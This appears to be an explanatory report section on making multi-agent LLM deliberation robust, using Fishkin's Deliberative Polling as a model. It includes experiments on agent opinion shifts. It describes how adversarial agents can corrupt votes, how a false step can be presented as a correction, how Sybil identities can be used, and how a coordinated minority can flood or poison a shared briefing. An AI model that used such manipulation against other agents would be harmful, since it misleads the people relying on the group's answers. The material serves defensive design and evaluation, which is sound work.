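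In round-robin reasoning, agents don't vote individually within a draft, so vote corruption in the usual sense disappears. But when one agent adds a false step, every other agent has to continue the text that contains it, so a persuasive adversary can influence them more directly than in a debate. The corrupted agents in these tests had only a fixed hint. An adversary that adapts to the draft could present a false step as a correction, which might make D much larger. An evaluator would also need private probes to measure belief contamination, because the agents no longer give their own answers.

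The added time and computation depend on how the agents run. With five drafts in parallel on a shared server, the method took only about 10% longer than separate voting, because the server could reuse its work on text it had already processed. Agents on different companies' servers could not share that work, and each draft would have to wait for every agent in turn. In another test, the method sent 4.5 times as many requests and 9.8 times as many input tokens.

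## What deliberative polling offers

Aggregation rules work with whatever answers a discussion produces, but a designer can also change how the discussion runs. One such design is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed and researchers have tested extensively on people. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark that compares chatbots' influence on people with that of Deliberative Polls, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has conducted more than 150 of these polls.

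### Fishkin's method

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe these steps:

1. **Random sample.** Organizers recruit a random sample of the population, stratified so that it includes the main social groups in proportion.
2. **First questionnaire.** Participants give their opinions before they see any material.
3. **Balanced briefing.** They receive arguments for and against each proposal. A committee whose members disagree about the topic checks the text for balance and accuracy.
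4. **Moderated small groups.** Organizers assign participants to groups at random. Moderators raise the arguments on both sides and keep their own views to themselves.
5. **Questions to experts.** Each group agrees on questions, and experts with competing views answer them in front of everyone.
6. **Confidential second questionnaire.** Participants answer the original questions again in private.
7. **Control group.** Where possible, a separate sample answers both questionnaires without the briefing or the discussions.

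Fishkin and Luskin explain that some polls add a questionnaire on arrival. Analysts can use it to separate changes that happened at home from those that happened at the event.

A Deliberative Poll measures considered opinion, meaning what people think after they have had time, information and discussion. Participants don't try to reach a consensus or take a show of hands, so a group of agents that needs a single answer still has to choose a rule for aggregating the answers to the second questionnaire. If that rule is a head count, false votes and persuaded agents' votes count as they would in any final vote.

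### Which part helps against which threat

| Part of the poll | Against vote corruption | Against belief contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample and identity checks | Limit the adversaries' share of votes | Limit the number of persuaders |
| Balanced briefing and experts | No direct effect | Supply arguments against a false claim |
| Moderation | No direct effect | Keeps one participant from dominating |
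| Small groups | No direct effect | Limit how many agents each adversary reaches |
| Confidential answers | No direct effect | Reduce the pressure to agree |
| Two questionnaires and a control group | No direct effect | Measure changes in belief |

Random sampling limits the votes an attacker can add only if the organizer also checks identities. Suppose a pool of 600 agents contains 20 adversaries. A random sample of 60 includes two of them on average, and five or more only about 4% of the time. But if an attacker registers 200 extra identities (a Sybil attack), a sample of the same size will include 16 or 17 adversaries on average.

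The second questionnaire works like a private probe, so it can reveal a change that an agent doesn't mention in the discussion. Confidentiality doesn't prevent false votes, because an adversary can also lie in private.

### How far two adversaries can reach

Suppose 60 agents, including two adversaries, discuss a question in ten groups of six. Each adversary talks to five other agents, so the two reach at most ten of the 58 honest agents directly. In general, the limit is

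A(g − 1)

where A is the number of adversaries and g is the group size. If both adversaries land in the same group, which happens 8.5% of the time, they reach only four honest agents.

This limit can decide the vote. Suppose 42 honest agents start with the right answer, and the other 16 share the adversaries' wrong answer. In one open discussion, the adversaries win if they persuade 13 of the 42. In separate groups of six, they can reach only ten honest agents, and even if all ten started with the right answer and then switched, the right answer would win 32 to 28.

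The protection lasts only while the groups stay separate. If all ten exposed agents adopt the false answer and the organizer then reshuffles everyone at random, 12 agents carry that answer into the next round. On average, about 33 of the other 48 agents will share a group with at least one of them. A summary sent to every group could spread the false claim to all the honest agents at once. Questions to experts are a safer link between groups, because an adversary may influence a question but doesn't write the answer.

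Small groups limit how many agents an adversary can reach, but they may not make it less persuasive to those agents. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, an honest agent was about as likely to end on the false answer when paired with one adversary as in a group of ten. Small groups also slow corrections, since an honest agent with decisive evidence can tell only five others.

Random assignment also lets an evaluator who knows which agents are adversarial use the groups without adversaries as a comparison. Suppose the number of right answers rises from 35 to 37 among the 48 unexposed agents and falls from 7 to 4 among the 10 exposed ones. The unexposed agents gain 4 percentage points and the exposed agents lose 30, so the estimated effect of the adversaries is a loss of 34 points. Two exposed groups are too few to rule out chance, so the evaluator would have to repeat the test on many questions.

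### America in One Room

Fishkin and colleagues' best-known test, "America in One Room", took place in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour) before and after the discussions. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questionnaires.

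On 26 of the proposals, the two main parties started far apart, with at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. On one of these, a proposal to admit fewer refugees, Republicans' average support fell from 7.05 to 4.72 and Democrats' from 3.30 to 2.39, which narrowed the gap from 3.75 points to 2.33. The control group's opinions hardly changed. But on the Green New Deal, a plan for public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap between the parties went from 4.59 to 4.98, a difference that could be due to chance.

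*The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from Stanford's research centre on democracy and development (CDDRL), reports significant short-term depolarization on 20 of the 26 proposals. But participants later went back to their old views, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). A second questionnaire at the end of an event therefore can't show how long a change will last.

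The experiment shows that people who disagree strongly can move closer together after a well-run discussion. Most of these proposals have no right answer, so the results don't show that people become more accurate.

### Do groups become more extreme?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein expected discussion to have the opposite effect. In *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), he warned of group polarization, in which a group moves further in the direction it already leaned. For example, people who tentatively favour gun control may favour it more strongly after discussing it together. He argues that this happens because most of the arguments they hear support the side they already favour, and because people adjust their views to fit in with the group.

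Fishkin and colleagues accept that Sunstein's argument applies to much ordinary political talk, but reply that a Deliberative Poll weakens both causes. Its briefing, moderators and experts supply arguments from both sides, and its confidential answers reduce the pressure to conform.

Records from 21 Deliberative Polls support this reply. They cover 372 small groups in Britain, the United States, the European Union, China, Australia and Bulgaria, and 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. The analysis puts opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses three measures:

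- **Homogenization** is the fall in the standard deviation of a group's opinions.
- **Polarization** is the movement of the group's average toward whichever end of the scale was nearer at the start.
- **Domination** is the movement of the group's average toward the initial average of its socially advantaged members, such as men or people with higher incomes.

| Measure | Share of cases in which it occurred | Average size |
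|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The negative figure for polarization means that groups moved slightly toward the middle on average. Although the averages are small, participants did change their opinions, and the average participant moved by 0.203.

In *Deliberation in group decisions*, Jachimowicz and Puppe also found moderation outside a Deliberative Poll. They had like-minded and mixed groups play a dictator game, in which players decide how to divide money. Deliberation moderated the players' preferences, contrary to the expectation that it would polarize them.

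We can learn little about a determined adversary from this evidence, and the polarization measure could even make a successful attack look healthy. If an adversary argues that a true claim is false, and the honest agents' average probability for the claim drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the measure records moderation. An evaluator should instead adapt the domination measure to track movement toward the adversary's answer.

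Fishkin and colleagues' reply also depends on safeguards that agent debates usually lack. Agents normally have no moderator and see one another's answers, and copies of one model tend to produce similar arguments. Even so, agents don't consistently polarize. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) tested 24 configurations of a group discussion and found an average shift of −0.09 scale points, close to zero. The standard deviation across configurations was 0.56, so some groups moved noticeably in one direction or the other. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026), agents rarely reversed a stated position, and discussion tended to strengthen their first leanings.

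### Rerunning a nuclear-power poll with agents

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) repeated a real Deliberative Poll with agents. In the 2017 poll, a South Korean panel considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The team created 498 agents, giving each one the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent from the survey records. The agents answered a first questionnaire, read short summaries of both sides, answered again and then debated for three rounds in 83 groups of six.

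In a control condition, the sealed monologue, each agent wrote the same number of messages but saw only its own. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among agents that took a side.

| | Before information | After briefing | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | n/a |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
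| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

The human panel supported resuming construction throughout, but after the debate a majority of agents opposed it for all six models. The models could all name the real panel's recommendation when asked directly, so ignorance of the outcome doesn't explain the mismatch. The agents' discussion was also much more limited than the panel's three-day session, which included moderators and experts.

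The last two columns matter most for measuring persuasion. They differ by at most 9 points, so most of the movement didn't require other agents. Support among the Qwen agents fell by 18 points during the debate, but it also fell by about 13 points in the monologue, so most of the drop isn't evidence of peer influence.

Peers did have some effect. In a separate test on Korean policy questions, Jang and colleagues compared each GPT-6-sol group's debate with a monologue by the same six agents, and compared that monologue with a repeat. The number of agents on each side differed by 0.32 more between debate and monologue than between the two monologues.

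In the same test, 48% of GPT-6-sol agents changed sides over three rounds when the prompt didn't mention their starting position, and none did when one line in the first round's prompt restated it. The other five models also changed sides much less often with that line. An organizer who copies an agent's answer from the first questionnaire into the prompt may therefore create the stability that the second questionnaire measures. Restating the answer could protect agents from an adversary, but it could also stop them from correcting mistakes.

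### What moves agents between the two questionnaires

*Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) used the profiles and questions from America in One Room to test how agents respond to a briefing without discussion. Five questions were about people in the opposing party, such as whether they think clearly. The human participants became 0.21 points less hostile on the 0 to 10 scale. Agents running on GPT-5.1 became 0.50 points more hostile, those on DeepSeek V3 barely changed, and those on three other models became 1.04 to 1.42 points less hostile. The comparison is uneven because the human participants also had a weekend of discussion.

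Wali and Tayyab then replaced the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. Hostility fell by 0.75 points with both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so irrelevant text moved the agents more than the whole event moved people. Fishkin's control group receives no material, so it would not reveal this effect. A poll of agents therefore needs a control group that reads neutral text, as tests of flip rates do.

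In an exploratory test, adding other agents' responses reduced GPT-5.1's shift from +0.50 to +0.17, closer to the human shift. It increased Gemini's shift from 6.5 times the human shift to 18 times.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, kept only the method's core sequence of a private answer, a small-group discussion and a second private answer. Unlike participants in a Deliberative Poll, the agents had to try to agree. Each group combined small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. When the agents estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, the average squared error of their private answers, on a logarithmic scale, fell from 0.230 before discussion to 0.159 afterwards.

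The agents also rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, and their ratings moved closer to the human reviewers' decisions. For 82 of the papers, the private ratings after discussion exactly matched the ratings the group had agreed on. No group contained an adversary, but the result shows that answering in private doesn't make an agent independent of a discussion it has just read. A false consensus could carry over into private answers in the same way.

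### Copies of a model are not a random sample

A random sample of people is informative because its members differ in ways that reflect the population. Copies of one model share their training, and giving them different biographies supplies only part of that variety. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-6-sol agents survey questions with five to nine options and asked for their top two. Two agents of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two people matched in the same way. Adding more agents gives a more precise estimate of the model's answers, which may be far from public opinion.

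Copies of one model are also a poor sample when the aim is a correct answer. In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' tests, groups of three copies did no better after discussion than the average of their first answers, while mixed groups improved. But the independent answers of Google's model beat the mixed groups on the jar task, and those of Anthropic's model beat them on the paper task. A designer who doesn't know which model is best for a task has a reason to mix them, but a handful of model families is not a random sample of any population.

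### When the briefing is the attack

The briefing is the one text that every participant reads, so a false claim in it bypasses the protection that small groups provide. In the example with 60 agents, such a claim would reach all 58 honest agents before any discussion began.

Agents may also trust an unsigned briefing more than they trust one another. Jang and colleagues showed agents an argument against their current position and varied only its stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 18.1% switched sides when the argument came from another participant, 33.5% when it came from an expert and 74.5% when it had no stated source. All six models were more easily persuaded by the unattributed argument than by a participant's. An adversary may therefore persuade more of the agents that read its claim by putting it in an unsigned briefing than by arguing for it as a participant.

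Checking identities doesn't solve this problem if participants help write the briefing. In *Evaluation of Alternative-Based Information Systems for Deliberative Polling using an Agentic Simulator*, Alssadi, Alawaji and colleagues (2026) simulated a poll of 1,000 authenticated voters who could submit arguments and link them to existing ones. Each voter saw up to 20 arguments per side, ranked by how many voters endorsed them and by their links to other popular arguments.

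In the attack, a coordinated minority submitted many arguments that all made the same two points, then linked them to the most popular arguments on both sides, which pushed other arguments off the list. Without the attack, the list covered about 81% of the distinct reasons voters had submitted so far. When a quarter of the voters took part in the attack, coverage fell to 34%. Giving less weight to links that few voters had made raised coverage to 46%. The simulation fixed each voter's opinion in advance, so it measured damage to the briefing but not to beliefs.

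A designer can avoid this attack by fixing the briefing before the agents join, as Fishkin's organizers do. The organizers also publish the briefing, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, so outsiders can look for errors. The briefing should stay in every agent's prompt, because discussion erased up to 72% of the most important facts in Wan and colleagues' experiments. If a model writes or checks the briefing, it should come from a different family than the participants, because a model may miss the same errors that its copies would believe.
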